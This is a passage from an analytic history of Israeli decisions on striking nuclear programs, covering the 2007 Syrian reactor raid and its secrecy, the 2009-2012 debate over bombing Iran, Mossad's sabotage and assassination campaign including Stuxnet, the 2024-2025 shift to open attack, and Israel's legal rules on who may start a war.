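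Israel's silence gave Assad an opportunity to play down the strike. Within hours, Syria's official news agency announced that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped munitions in the desert without doing any damage. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. Olmert asked Egypt and Jordan to keep quiet as well. In Washington, Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Rice, who was negotiating with North Korea over its own nuclear program, persuaded Bush to respect Israel's request. The silence also left room for diplomacy. Israel and Syria held indirect peace talks through Turkey in 2008, and according to the Israelis nobody mentioned the reactor.

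As Yadlin had predicted, Assad never retaliated, but that is only moderate evidence that Israel's silence was the reason. He had also stayed out of the 2006 war, when nobody was trying to spare him embarrassment, and he still did nothing when American officials made the whole story public in April 2008. Either the silence mattered only in the first weeks, when he would have been angriest, or he was never going to fight over the reactor. An Israeli prime minister could not have known which was true in September 2007, and saying nothing was an easy precaution.

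### What the silence cost Olmert

The army's censor barred Israeli journalists from using Israeli sources to report the raid, so they quoted foreign newspapers. Melman writes that most of the foreign reports had themselves come from Israeli leaders and generals. The public therefore learned roughly what had happened from people who did not have to defend it under their own names.

Ynet's *Alleged operation in Syria boosts Olmert's popularity* describes a Dahaf institute poll published later that September. It found that 78 percent of respondents supported the decision to launch the operation, which their government had not admitted, and 10 percent opposed it. The share who rated Olmert's performance as good rose from 25 to 35 percent. Gulf News' *Olmert popularity soars after Syria air strike* reports a sample of 441 people and a margin of error of 4 points, so the rise was probably real.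 But 63 percent were still dissatisfied with him, and 70 percent said the raid had not changed their opinion of him.

Labor politicians complained to Hoffman that Barak was doing Olmert's "dirty work" while the prime minister got the credit, almost the reverse of what Olmert had feared in August. Benjamin Netanyahu, the leader of the opposition, could not easily attack a strike that Olmert had told him about in advance. Two weeks after the raid, he said on television that he had supported it, becoming the first prominent Israeli to confirm that something had happened.

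Unlike Begin, Olmert gave up the chance to claim his raid in front of voters. Claiming it probably would not have saved him, because he announced his resignation in July 2008 over corruption investigations that a popular raid could not have ended. He could not even use the raid in his own defense. Testifying at his trial in 2011, he spoke only of "a piece of information" that had reached his desk, after which nothing would be the same.

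### The American disclosure and the inspectors

By the spring of 2008 the Bush administration thought the danger of Syrian retaliation had passed, and members of Congress were angry about the secrecy. With Olmert's reluctant agreement, officials briefed congressional committees and reporters on 24 April. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said that Syria had been building a secret reactor that was "not intended for peaceful purposes". One official told reporters that the administration hoped disclosure would push North Korea to account for its nuclear exports and remind other governments that Iran might be hiding things too.

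Syria had already removed much of the evidence. Its workers covered the ruins with tarpaulins, blew up what remained of the building on 10 October 2007, buried the site and put a new building on top. The demolition briefly exposed the heavy concrete rooms around the reactor, and American analysts found these rooms where they had expected them from the photographs.

IAEA inspectors got one day at the site, in June 2008. They found particles of man-made uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs, and later also reported graphite. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, as WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) notes. This gave Israel's claim far more support than Begin ever got from outside experts. The evidence on whether Syria had a weapons program beyond the reactor had hardly improved since Hayden's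 briefing.

Syria did not rebuild after the raid, whereas Iraq pursued a larger secret program after the bombing of Osirak. Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help, and from 2011 Assad was fighting a civil war. In 2014 the Islamic State captured the area around the site. Melman and many other Israelis credit the raid with keeping plutonium out of the group's hands. That assumes Assad's army would have left the material behind when it retreated, though a reactor damaged in the war would have been dangerous in any case.

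### The admission of 2018

On 21 March 2018 the Israeli army published footage and confirmed that its aircraft had destroyed the reactor. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018) suggested that the government might be sending a message to Iran. Others in Israel suspected that the censor wanted to help Olmert, whose memoir came out at the same time. Melman offers a better-supported explanation, that journalists had petitioned the Supreme Court and the censor gave way after months of delay. A Ynet commentary traces the case to interviews that Olmert and Dagan had recorded for an Israeli television channel, but describes the court's intervention as a recommendation rather than an order.

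Once they could speak publicly, the men who had kept the secret for a decade spent a week accusing one another. Olmert told interviewers that Barak's objections had been excuses, and Barak contrasted himself with a man who had never planned an operation. Pardo praised both for the strike but said they had turned it into a "war of egos". He also doubted that March 2018 was the right time to publish, and said that eight years earlier or eight years later might have been better.

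## The strike on Iran that was debated and not ordered, 2009 to 2012

In 2007, Barak argued with Olmert over when to bomb Syria's reactor and also gave the General Staff a written order to plan a large attack on Iran. *The Secret History of the Push to Strike Iran* (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2019) describes the order, drawing on interviews with dozens of American, Israeli and European officials. Barak told Bergman and Mazzetti that the army still had no feasible plan at the end of 2008. Olmert was in no hurry for one. He recalls thinking that Israel should not lead an attack on Iran and could survive an Iranian bomb.

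Netanyahu became prime minister again in March 2009 and kept Barak as defense minister. That July, Netanyahu told Robert Gates, the US secretary of defense, that bombing Iran might bring down its government and that Iran's response would be limited. Gates writes in his memoir that Netanyahu drew the wrong lesson from Iraq and Syria, which had not hit back after losing their reactors. Iran, Gates argues, had a capable military and could call on Hezbollah.

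### The order of 2010

In 2010, Netanyahu and Barak met five other senior ministers to discuss a subject other than Iran. As Gabi Ashkenazi, the chief of staff, and Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, were about to leave, Netanyahu told them to raise Israel's forces to "P Plus", a code for preparing to strike. He gave the order rather casually, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel leaders ordered preparedness for Iran strike in 2010* (2012). The Israeli television program *Uvda* revealed the order in November 2012.

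Ashkenazi and Dagan both objected. Ashkenazi said nobody should give such an order unless they were sure they wanted a war, because the preparations could start one. "This accordion produces music when you play with it," he said, according to East Idaho News' *Israel Ordered Iran Strike Preparations in 2010, Says New Report*. Dagan said the order might be illegal without the cabinet's approval. Netanyahu and Barak dropped the order. Barak later told *Uvda* that an alert lasting hours or days does not force Israel to attack.

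Bergman and Mazzetti describe a similar confrontation, possibly the same one, in November 2010 at Mossad headquarters, where Netanyahu and Barak presented an attack plan to the service chiefs. Ashkenazi said that the army had made great progress but had not reached "operational capability". Dagan, who was running the sabotage campaign against Iran's program, said that a war could undo what the campaign had achieved. Yuval Diskin, the head of Shin Bet, told Netanyahu and Barak that they had no authority to go to war on their own.

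### Unable or unwilling

Barak says Ashkenazi stopped the attack by saying that the army could not carry it out. Ashkenazi denies this. Ynet's *Was Israel on verge of war in 2010?* reports that he said in private that he had "prepared the option" and that "the army was ready for a strike," but that he had also warned that attacking then would be a strategic mistake.

The difference matters because ministers can overrule a chief of staff who thinks an attack unwise, as Barak himself insists, but can hardly overrule one who says his forces can't carry it out. David Ivry, who commanded the air force in 1981, said in Al Arabiya's *Prime Minister Netanyahu can't fly solo in Israel to attack Iran* that an air force commander who calls a mission impossible or too risky has "a veto, de facto". If Ashkenazi presented a strategic objection as a military one, he exceeded his authority. If the army really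 wasn't ready, it was his job to say so, and Barak's complaint is that he should have had it ready.

Neither Barak nor Ashkenazi is a neutral witness. They had clashed so badly that the police investigated their relationship, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Why did Barak leak details of Iran attack plans?*, and Ashkenazi would not have wanted to be remembered as the general who left Israel without an option. They may also have meant different things by "capability". In January 2012 Barak told The New York Times that Israel should attack only if it could cause a major delay to Iran's program and withstand the counterattack, had at least tacit support, particularly from America, and had exhausted the alternatives. Under the first condition, a general could honestly report that Israel was not ready even if its aircraft were.

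### The two ministers who changed their minds

Within a year of the November meeting, Ashkenazi, Dagan and Diskin had all left their posts. The account of what happened next comes mostly from interviews Barak recorded for a book about himself. Israel's Channel 2 aired them in August 2015, although he tried to stop the broadcast.

In the recordings, which Ynet's *Barak* quotes at length, Barak says that the new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, confirmed in 2011 that the army could attack, with "all the limitations, all the risks". Gantz opposed an attack, according to three officials who spoke to Bergman and Mazzetti, but did not say it was impossible. Netanyahu, Barak and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, decided to take the plan to the "octet", an inner group of eight ministers, and then to the cabinet.

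Netanyahu was supposed to secure the support of Moshe Yaalon, a former chief of staff, and Yuval Steinitz, the finance minister, before the meeting. Netanyahu reported that both were in favor. At the meeting, the officers explained the difficulties, including possible losses, and Barak says he watched the two ministers "melting", in Gant News's translation. He blames Netanyahu for either not preparing them or misjudging how firm their support was. Barak says their two votes would have produced a majority of five or six, and the cabinet might then have approved an attack.

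Steinitz would neither confirm nor deny this, and Yaalon declined to comment. Barak had some reason to exaggerate, because the story makes him look more resolute than Netanyahu and the two ministers, who by 2015 were among the most outspoken hawks on Iran. But Yaalon's public remarks at the time suggest he was uneasy about the process. When asked in February 2012 how Israel would approve an attack, he told Army Radio that the decision was not for two people, "nor three, nor eight".

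### The zone of immunity

Barak's main argument for acting soon was that Iran would enter a "zone of immunity", after which its sites would be too well protected for an Israeli strike to be worth the risk. In November 2011 he said this would take "probably three quarters" of a year, according to The Washington Institute. He was thinking above all of Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which a source working for British intelligence had discovered in 2008.

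The deadline for a strike depended on how deep Iran could put its centrifuges and how deep the attacker's bombs could reach, not on how soon Iran could build a bomb, so it differed between attackers. +972 Magazine's *Tenderizing the opposition to war with Iran* relays Israeli estimates from early 2012 that the program would be immune to an Israeli strike in nine months and to an American one in 15. The Americans were developing a 30,000-pound bomb for buried targets and had bombers that could carry it, while Israel had neither. Leon Panetta, who succeeded Gates in 2011, told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". *Restraining an Ally* (Sobelman, 2018), which draws on both men's memoirs and interviews with American and Israeli officials, quotes the remark.

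The two governments also disagreed about what they had to prevent. Israel wanted to stop Iran from becoming able to build a nuclear bomb quickly, while President Barack Obama was prepared to wait until Iran tried to build one. American planners therefore had time for sanctions and talks. Panetta tried to reassure Barak by showing him a secret video of the bunker-buster bomb destroying a full-size replica of Fordow in an American desert.

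Barak was impressed by the bomb but doubted whether Obama would order its use. "There are no future contracts in statesmanship," he says he told Obama, meaning that no leader can promise what he will do in a year or two. Panetta admitted in his memoir that the United States was asking for "a lot of trust". Theorists use the same commitment problem to explain preventive war, although here Israel doubted a promise from its ally rather than its enemy.

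The argument had two weaknesses. In 1981 and 2007 the deadline was the startup of a reactor, but no single event would make Iran immune, and the date kept moving. Even a timely strike might also have gained very little. Barak was preparing to risk a regional war for a delay that Iran might make up before the next Israeli election. One former official told congressional researchers that a strike would delay Iran by only six months, according to Ynet's *Iran strike to halt nuke project by 6 months* (2012). The Pentagon's estimate for Obama was a year or two.

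### The retired chiefs go public

On 6 January 2011, his last day as head of Mossad, Dagan told a group of journalists that Netanyahu was exaggerating the danger from Iran and drifting toward a war that would set Israel against the United States. In May he called an attack a "stupid thing" at a conference in Jerusalem. The following spring he made his case on American television. Diskin went further in April 2012, telling a public meeting that he did not trust Netanyahu and Barak and that they were led by "messianic feelings". Ashkenazi, who was milder, wanted covert action, diplomacy and sanctions first, backed by a credible military threat.

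Israelis were used to retired officers criticizing past wars. *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, a study of the former chiefs' campaign, points out that this debate took place before any attack, and partly in the foreign media. Amos Yadlin, who had left Military Intelligence in 2010, told its author that Dagan should have resigned if he felt so strongly. Yadlin complained that Israel had spent a fortune trying to learn what Iran was thinking, while Dagan was revealing Israel's own debate to Iran for free.

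The campaign's effect on foreign governments is hard to judge. In The Jerusalem Post that spring, Katz noted that the former chiefs might be making Israel's threat look empty, or might be making it more frightening by describing the prime minister as a fanatic. He also warned that Dagan, Ashkenazi and Olmert all had political ambitions. In Israel, the dissent made it harder to win support for the plan, since ministers could now oppose an attack without seeming naive about security.

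### What Washington did

American officials became alarmed in the autumn of 2011. Netanyahu had ordered the army and Mossad to be ready to attack within 15 days, and American intelligence detected Israeli aircraft probing Iran's air defenses. Panetta flew to Israel in October and asked for early warning of any strike, but Barak and Netanyahu refused. In January 2012 Barak called Panetta to put off a joint exercise planned for the spring, because he did not want hundreds of American troops in Israel if it decided to attack.

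The White House decided neither to join nor to obstruct an Israeli strike, but tried to prevent one. It sent a senior official to Israel every few weeks, partly because Netanyahu could hardly attack just before or after receiving a guest. Aides called this "Bibisitting". American officials told Israeli newspapers that Israel's service chiefs all opposed a strike. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said of an Israeli attack, "I don't want to be complicit if they choose to do it."

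Obama also gave Israel part of what it wanted. In December 2011 Congress passed sanctions on Iran's central bank and oil trade that his administration had been holding in reserve, and he put them into effect. The European Union followed with an oil embargo, and Iran's crude exports eventually fell by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that Obama would have imposed the sanctions anyway but that Israel's threats brought them forward, perhaps by a year. American diplomats also used the threats, warning China and other buyers of Iranian oil that sanctions were the alternative to a war. In March 2012 Obama said publicly that he did not bluff about stopping an Iranian bomb, but he refused to name a point at which he would attack.

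### Two elections

Israeli politicians were preparing for an early election in the spring of 2012, and Katz considered how attacking Iran before the vote would affect Netanyahu. A successful attack might help him, as the 1981 raid was thought to have helped Begin. But Iran and Hezbollah would probably fire missiles at Israeli cities, and the casualties could lose him the election. Waiting was safer because he led in the polls, although he might lose anyway and never get the chance to attack. Barak had more to gain from a crisis, because his small new party was campaigning on little except his fitness to be defense minister.

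Netanyahu dropped the early election in May, when Shaul Mofaz brought the Kadima party into the government for a few weeks. By November Mofaz was running against him in a new campaign, with posters that showed a mushroom cloud and the slogan "Bibi will get us in trouble". Mofaz evidently thought that talk of attacking Iran was losing Netanyahu votes.

Barak writes in his memoir that in the summer of 2012 one of Netanyahu's confidants sounded him out about attacking two weeks before the American election of 6 November, when Obama could not risk abandoning Israel. Barak called this "a political trap for the president". Some American officials suspected that Netanyahu also hoped to help Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate and a former colleague of his.

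By then Barak was having doubts. In September he met Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, in Chicago. According to several accounts that Sobelman cites, Barak told Obama through Emanuel, without telling Netanyahu, that he no longer favored a strike. Bergman and Mazzetti found no evidence that Barak had turned on Netanyahu, though the meeting ended the two men's alliance. Barak's own explanation is that there was too little time between a joint exercise with the Americans and the U.S. election. According to Jewish Ledger, he said in the recordings that Israel could not try "to force America to be party to" a strike just as American troops arrived for a planned drill. The exercise was probably the one he had postponed in January.

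On 27 September Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran would reach the critical stage in the spring or summer of 2013. This put off any attack until after both elections.

### Blocked or bluffing

Netanyahu insists that the threat to strike was real. "If I'd had a majority, I would have done it," he told Bergman and Mazzetti. Some officials who worked for him are not so sure. Tamir Pardo, who followed Dagan at Mossad, took seriously the order to be ready in 15 days, but also thought Netanyahu might be signaling to the Americans. In remarks that Sobelman quotes, Pardo said that only one or two people could know about a deception on that scale, and that he might have been among those deceived. A former security official suspected that Netanyahu and Barak simply enjoyed discussing a war "with a cigar in their hands".

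The military preparations can't show whether Israel meant to strike, because a convincing bluff would have needed real preparations too. Barak said Americans believed the threat because "it was all real", but conceded that this "doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it". The arguments with the service chiefs are not much better as evidence. Barak knew that some of the chiefs spoke to their American counterparts every day, so even what was said in a closed meeting could have been meant for Washington.

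Actions that the two men meant to hide from the Americans would be more useful evidence. The best example is the private approach to Barak in the summer of 2012, which could not have frightened anyone because it was secret. It suggests that Netanyahu, or someone close to him, was considering a real attack, though the story rests on Barak's word. Barak's complaint about Yaalon and Steinitz also suggests that the intent was real, because a prime minister who was only bluffing had little reason to count their votes.

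Netanyahu, however, never forced a decision, and none of these accounts describes a formal vote on attacking Iran. Begin held and won his vote in 1980 despite opposition from two service chiefs and several ministers. He did have the support of his chief of staff, which Netanyahu never had from his. Begin and Olmert also said nothing in public before they attacked, while Netanyahu and Barak spent a year hinting to newspapers. The hints look more like bargaining than preparation for a surprise attack, although Iran was expecting to be attacked anyway.

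Minutes of the octet's meeting in 2011 would help show whether Netanyahu wanted to attack Iran or was bluffing. If he already knew that Yaalon and Steinitz would refuse, he was probably staging the discussion, but if their refusal surprised him, as Barak says, he probably wanted the attack. A fixed date for the strike, with orders to prepare hospitals and shelters for it, would also suggest that he was sincere. Evidence that Netanyahu and Barak had privately agreed on which American concessions would be enough to call off the strike would suggest a bluff.

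On the present evidence, the two men probably wanted an attack if others would share responsibility for it, and used the threat for bargaining in the meantime. Bergman took a similar view in 2012, according to JTA, describing them as both preparing an attack and putting up a front to win tougher sanctions. If this reading is right, the service chiefs and the two ministers stopped a proposal that Netanyahu was not willing to fight very hard for.

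The campaign also had a result he did not want. Obama had opened a secret channel to Iran through Oman. Burns and Dennis Ross, two of the officials involved, say that fear of an Israeli strike made the administration pursue talks more urgently. Ned Price, a former spokesman for Obama's National Security Council, disagrees, pointing out that Obama had promised such diplomacy in 2007. The talks led to the nuclear agreement of 2015, which Netanyahu called a "historic mistake". Dagan said Netanyahu had helped bring the agreement about by convincing the world that he was about to attack.

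## Sabotage and assassination in Iran, and the turn to open attack

While Netanyahu and Barak were arguing with the service chiefs about bombing Iran, Mossad was attacking the nuclear program by other means. Ariel Sharon had put Meir Dagan in charge of Mossad in 2002, and Dagan made stopping Iran its main goal. Over the next two decades Israeli agents sabotaged equipment, killed scientists and stole documents. Israel rarely admitted any of this at the time. The most detailed account comes from ten current and former intelligence officials who spoke anonymously to ProPublica after the June 2025 war. They were describing their own side's successes, and outsiders cannot check much of what they said.

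### Why hide an attack

Horschig, in *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, calls covert force a third option for governments that find diplomacy ineffective and war unwise. Israel had a military reason to choose it, because saboteurs did not have to destroy the whole program at once. Many analysts doubted that the Israeli air force could take on Iran's sites alone, according to Stabroek News' *Israel keeps Mossad chief on for Iran “shadow war”* (2009).

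An air strike would also have put Iran's leaders under pressure to retaliate, and Hezbollah had tens of thousands of missiles to do it with. After an unexplained explosion, Iran's leaders could blame an accident or say nothing. In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rival powers often know about each other's secret operations and help keep them quiet so that a conflict doesn't grow. According to Lawfare, he finds that this can work even after an operation is exposed, because a government that won't admit to an attack is still showing some restraint. Shulsky (2019) explains in a review of the book that secrecy also avoids rousing hawkish opinion in both countries. Israel's planners reasoned similarly when they kept silent about bombing Syria's reactor.

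Carson told E-International Relations that his theory covers limited wars, and that states often hide peacetime operations for other reasons. Still, Iran's reaction to the Stuxnet computer worm in 2010 looked much like what he describes. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Westerners had sent a virus but that his staff had caught it before it did any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. Iran did not always hold back, though. In 2012 bombers attacked Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia and killed five Israeli tourists in Bulgaria, though this was still far short of a missile war. Investigators suspected Iran or Hezbollah.

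Covert action was also easier to approve. Mossad answers to the prime minister, so approving an operation short of war involved far fewer people than the cabinet decision that Dagan had insisted on in 2010. Few people could criticize the operation afterward, either. *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint* cites an interview in which the journalist Ronen Bergman said that even the intelligence services' annual budget escapes effective public oversight.

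Covert action also had disadvantages. Agents could be careless, as Mossad's apparently were when they killed a Hamas official in Dubai in 2010 while traveling on fake British and Irish passports. Some Israeli analysts wanted Dagan removed over the diplomatic damage, while his defenders pointed to his work against Iran, according to The Forward's *Mossad Head Seen as Key in Campaign Against Iran*.

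Sabotage also gives the target reasons to repair the damage, hide its work and continue. Singh (2021), in *The Limits of Military Coercion in Halting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Programme*, argues that sabotage cannot persuade a government to give up its program, because the attacker has no believable reward to offer. Israel could promise to stop once Iran abandoned its program, but Iran's leaders knew that their country would then be easier to attack.

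### Stuxnet and the centrifuge counts

Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuge motors and hid the change from the operators. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Singh, they launched it in three waves between June 2009 and April 2010. Singh quotes very large claims about its effect from an employee of the security company Kaspersky, who thought it might have set Iran back "five years or more", and from the German expert Ralph Langner, who called it "nearly as effective as a military strike". In 2025 RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, still described its impact as "catastrophic".

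IAEA inspectors reported on the centrifuges at Natanz every few months, and their figures suggest real damage on a smaller scale. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these figures to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In the worst-affected section of the plant, 12 of 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges) were enriching uranium in June 2009. By November only six were, and by the end of January Iran had disconnected 11. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts.

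A thousand centrifuges was about one in nine of the 8,692 that Iran had installed by November 2009. (RTÉ gives a total of only 5,000, which would make it one in five.) Iran's centrifuges were so unreliable that a tenth of them could break in an ordinary year, so Stuxnet, if it was responsible, caused roughly an extra year's worth of breakdowns.

Meanwhile, Iran's rate of enriched uranium production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage was at its worst, and stayed at the higher level for months. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why*.

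Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, concludes from such data that the evidence of serious damage is circumstantial and that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran on balance. One of her reasons, according to Singh, is that false confidence in the worm made negotiations seem less urgent. That is possible, but it is much harder to show than that Stuxnet caused no large setback.

The output figures don't rule out a delay, because Iran might have produced more without the worm. Barzashka herself allows for this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Albright and colleagues found that Natanz produced far less than its machines should have, and used more raw material for each kilogram of product during 2010. A later study by Albright's institute, reported by Dawn, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but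 not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. That conclusion fits the inspectors' figures best. A confidential American study reportedly put the delay at one to two years, which is believable for the plant's expansion but not for the stockpile, and a five-year delay is not believable for either.

### Dagan's alternative to a strike

Between 2010 and 2012 Israel killed at least four Iranian nuclear scientists and narrowly missed another, according to ProPublica. The survivor, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, later ran Iran's nuclear agency. Men on motorcycles attached small bombs to the scientists' cars in traffic. Mossad wanted to deprive Iran of expertise and to frighten promising young scientists away from weapons work. Some scientists reportedly left the program, but centrifuge counts don't measure fear or lost expertise, so any estimate of how long the killings delayed the program is guesswork.

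The campaign gave Mossad its own Iran policy. Dagan had long preferred small, deniable operations to large-scale force, and in 2007 he urged the Americans to support dissidents and ethnic minorities inside Iran, according to War on the Rocks. When he argued against bombing, he could offer ministers an alternative. In an undated speech reported in LobeLog's *Meir Dagan says Iran nuclear threat is overhyped*, he said there were "tools and methods that are much more effective" than a military strike.

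Dagan could also point to a later date for an Iranian bomb. In June 2009, when the government kept him on for the Iran campaign, he said that Iran could have its first warhead by 2014. On leaving office in January 2011, he told journalists that it could not build a bomb until 2015. Critics on the right complained that he had removed the urgency behind sanctions and a possible strike, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Mossad playing a new Iran game*. The article presented the new date as a good argument for more sanctions and sabotage.

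Dagan's new date was about a year later than his previous one, but a year and a half had passed between them, so by his own estimates Iran was still getting closer to a bomb, only more slowly. He was also judging the results of his own campaign, using intelligence that most ministers could not check. Ministers who wanted to avoid a war still had strong reason to believe him. Ehud Olmert had publicly praised him while prime minister, and officials had leaked hints of Mossad's successes to reassure Israelis about Iran.

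Dagan was right that Iran would have no bomb by 2015, but sabotage was only part of the reason. Iran had halted its dedicated weapons program in 2003 and had not decided to restart it. The 2015 nuclear agreement then capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, which reduced it far more than any sabotage had.

### The archive, Natanz and Fakhrizadeh

In 2018 Mossad agents broke into an unguarded warehouse in Tehran, cut open the safes and drove more than 1,000 pounds of documents and computer disks to Azerbaijan. This was Iran's nuclear archive, and much of it concerned weapons work from before 2003. The theft was valuable politically but did not slow the program. On 30 April Netanyahu presented the files on television as proof that Iran had lied about its intentions, and eight days later Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement. Trump had promised to withdraw since his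 first campaign, so the files probably strengthened his case without changing his mind. If they did influence him, the theft helped free Iran to enrich more uranium than the agreement allowed.

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. That November Mossad killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's weapons work, with a remotely operated machine gun that used facial recognition. In April 2021 another explosion cut off power at Natanz. Most observers blamed Israel for both explosions.

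The last two attacks may also have been aimed at American diplomacy. Mossad killed Fakhrizadeh after Joe Biden won the American election on a promise to revive the nuclear agreement, and the blackout came a week after Biden's negotiators began talks in Vienna. According to Singh, some observers took the blackout as a warning to Biden not to rejoin the agreement without more concessions from Iran.

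Killing Fakhrizadeh probably delayed the program only briefly, since experts cited by Singh thought it was too advanced to depend on a few people. Iran's parliament reacted within days by ordering enrichment to 20 percent. After the April blackout, intelligence officials told reporters that Iran might need nine months to restore production at Natanz, but within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent in another part of the complex. Iran's leaders might have raised enrichment both times anyway to strengthen their position in the talks, but they presented the increase to 60 percent as a response to the sabotage. In June 2021 drones hit a centrifuge factory at Karaj, and Iran later moved some of that work underground.

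### How an open attack became less dangerous

By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of how Iran used its program during the regional war. Sabotaging centrifuges had become less useful, because Iran already had a large stock of uranium that needed little more enrichment. Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modeling and metallurgy that could help them build a weapon. American officials did not think Iran had decided to build one, but by July American intelligence agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a bomb.

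The danger of retaliation had made covert action attractive, but it shrank during the same year. On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Damascus and killed seven officers of the Revolutionary Guards. Iran responded on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. Many of the missiles failed at launch, and Israel, the United States and Arab partners shot down most of the rest. Six days later Israel destroyed air-defense equipment near an Iranian nuclear site.

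In September Israel detonated explosives hidden in Hezbollah's pagers, then killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles in airstrikes. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October. More got through than in April, but they did little serious damage.

Israel's reply on 26 October hit missile factories and air defenses. It destroyed twelve of the mixers Iran used to make solid missile fuel. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, it also eliminated all of Iran's S-300s, its best air-defense systems. Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* emphasizes damage to their radars, which would be easier to replace. In December Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and Israeli aircraft could cross Syria at little risk.

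Iranian officials had tried to use the nuclear program as a deterrent. In April 2024 a Revolutionary Guards commander warned that Iran might reconsider its ban on nuclear weapons if Israel attacked its nuclear sites. By October, when an attack was more likely, such threats had become rare. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* takes this as a sign that Iran's leaders had come to believe the threats would invite an attack. The decline could have other explanations, including a new and more moderate president. In any case, the threats did not stop Israel from bombing Iran twice.

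### Whether sabotage was a substitute or a preparation

Before dawn on 13 June 2025, about 70 Mossad agents inside Iran attacked air-defense batteries and missile launchers with drones and missiles, according to ProPublica. Mossad had trained the agents, who were Iranians and other foreigners, for months, and unwitting truck drivers had smuggled in parts for their weapons. The Israeli air force then bombed Iran for days without losing a plane. On the first morning it killed 11 nuclear scientists at home, using Mossad's information about where they slept. An Israeli official claimed that the agents had destroyed every battery assigned to them, while Iranian media reported that the agents had missed. Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, gave a similar account of the smuggled weapons, also from an Israeli source, but could not verify it.

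For most of the period, sabotage was probably a substitute for an attack that Israel could not or would not carry out. Mossad had begun to rely on foreign agents under Dagan, who opposed an air strike, and the military started planning the 2025 campaign only in mid-2024. Some evidence suggests that Israel had been preparing for an open attack for longer. Its pilots, for example, had secretly flown over Iran since 2016. Whatever its original purpose, the network of agents made a strike easier, because agents who could follow a scientist to his car could also find out where he slept.

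Supporters of the covert campaign could answer that it delayed Iran's program until Israel could attack under better conditions. In the meantime, however, Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent grew from nothing in 2010 to 408.6 kilograms by the spring of 2025, enough for about nine weapons if enriched further.

Mossad also could not deal with Fordow, the mountain plant that Israel's bombs still could not reach. Military planners proposed to smuggle in commandos who would storm the plant, blow up the centrifuges and escape with the uranium. David Barnea, the head of Mossad, had overseen the killing of Fakhrizadeh, but he thought this plan was far too risky because Iran might kill the commandos or take them hostage. He and other officials came to believe that Trump might send American bombers to attack the plant.

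## Israeli law on who may start a war

Israeli law requires ministers to decide together on an open attack that will probably start a war. The rule is in section 40 of Basic Law: The Government, one of the laws that serve Israel in place of a single written constitution. Mossad's sabotage in Iran, by contrast, needed little more than the prime minister's approval.

According to the Knesset's English text of the law, the state needs a decision by "the Government", meaning the full cabinet, to start a war or a significant military operation "liable to lead, at a level of probability close to certainty, to war". The cabinet may delegate this power to the Security Cabinet, permanently or for a single case. The Security Cabinet may use it only if the prime minister finds that state security or foreign relations, including the need for secrecy, require the smaller group to decide. The prime minister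 cannot decide alone, and emergency regulations cannot suspend these rules.

The prime minister still has some influence over who votes. By law the Security Cabinet includes the prime minister and the ministers of defense, justice, foreign affairs, internal security and finance. The full cabinet can add others, up to half its own number, but only if the prime minister proposes them.

### Telling the Knesset

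The Knesset does not vote before a war begins. The government must notify the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee "as soon as possible", and the prime minister must also inform the full Knesset. If the Security Cabinet made the decision, the first notice goes to a subcommittee and to the full cabinet. The law sets no deadline. *Government Bills* (2018), published in Reshumot, the official gazette, explains that the timing depends on weighing parliamentary oversight against the army's need for secrecy. A government may therefore be able to tell the Knesset after its aircraft have landed. Begin could have accepted this rule, since he kept the 1981 raid from the Knesset because he expected leaks.

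The legal reasoning is that the government already answers to the Knesset, which can remove it. But to do so, a majority of members would have to agree on a replacement government, which would be difficult in the first week of a war. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Even so, Perl Finkel and Sher (2018) point out in *Who Will Make the Decision?* that Lyndon Johnson fought in Vietnam on a congressional resolution that was not a declaration of war.

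### The clause for two ministers

Until 2018, section 40 said only that the state could begin a war "pursuant to a Government decision", and another section stopped the full cabinet from delegating that power. In December 2016 a committee under Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, recommended letting the Security Cabinet approve military action under section 40, mainly for speed and secrecy. The government published a bill on 1 January 2018.

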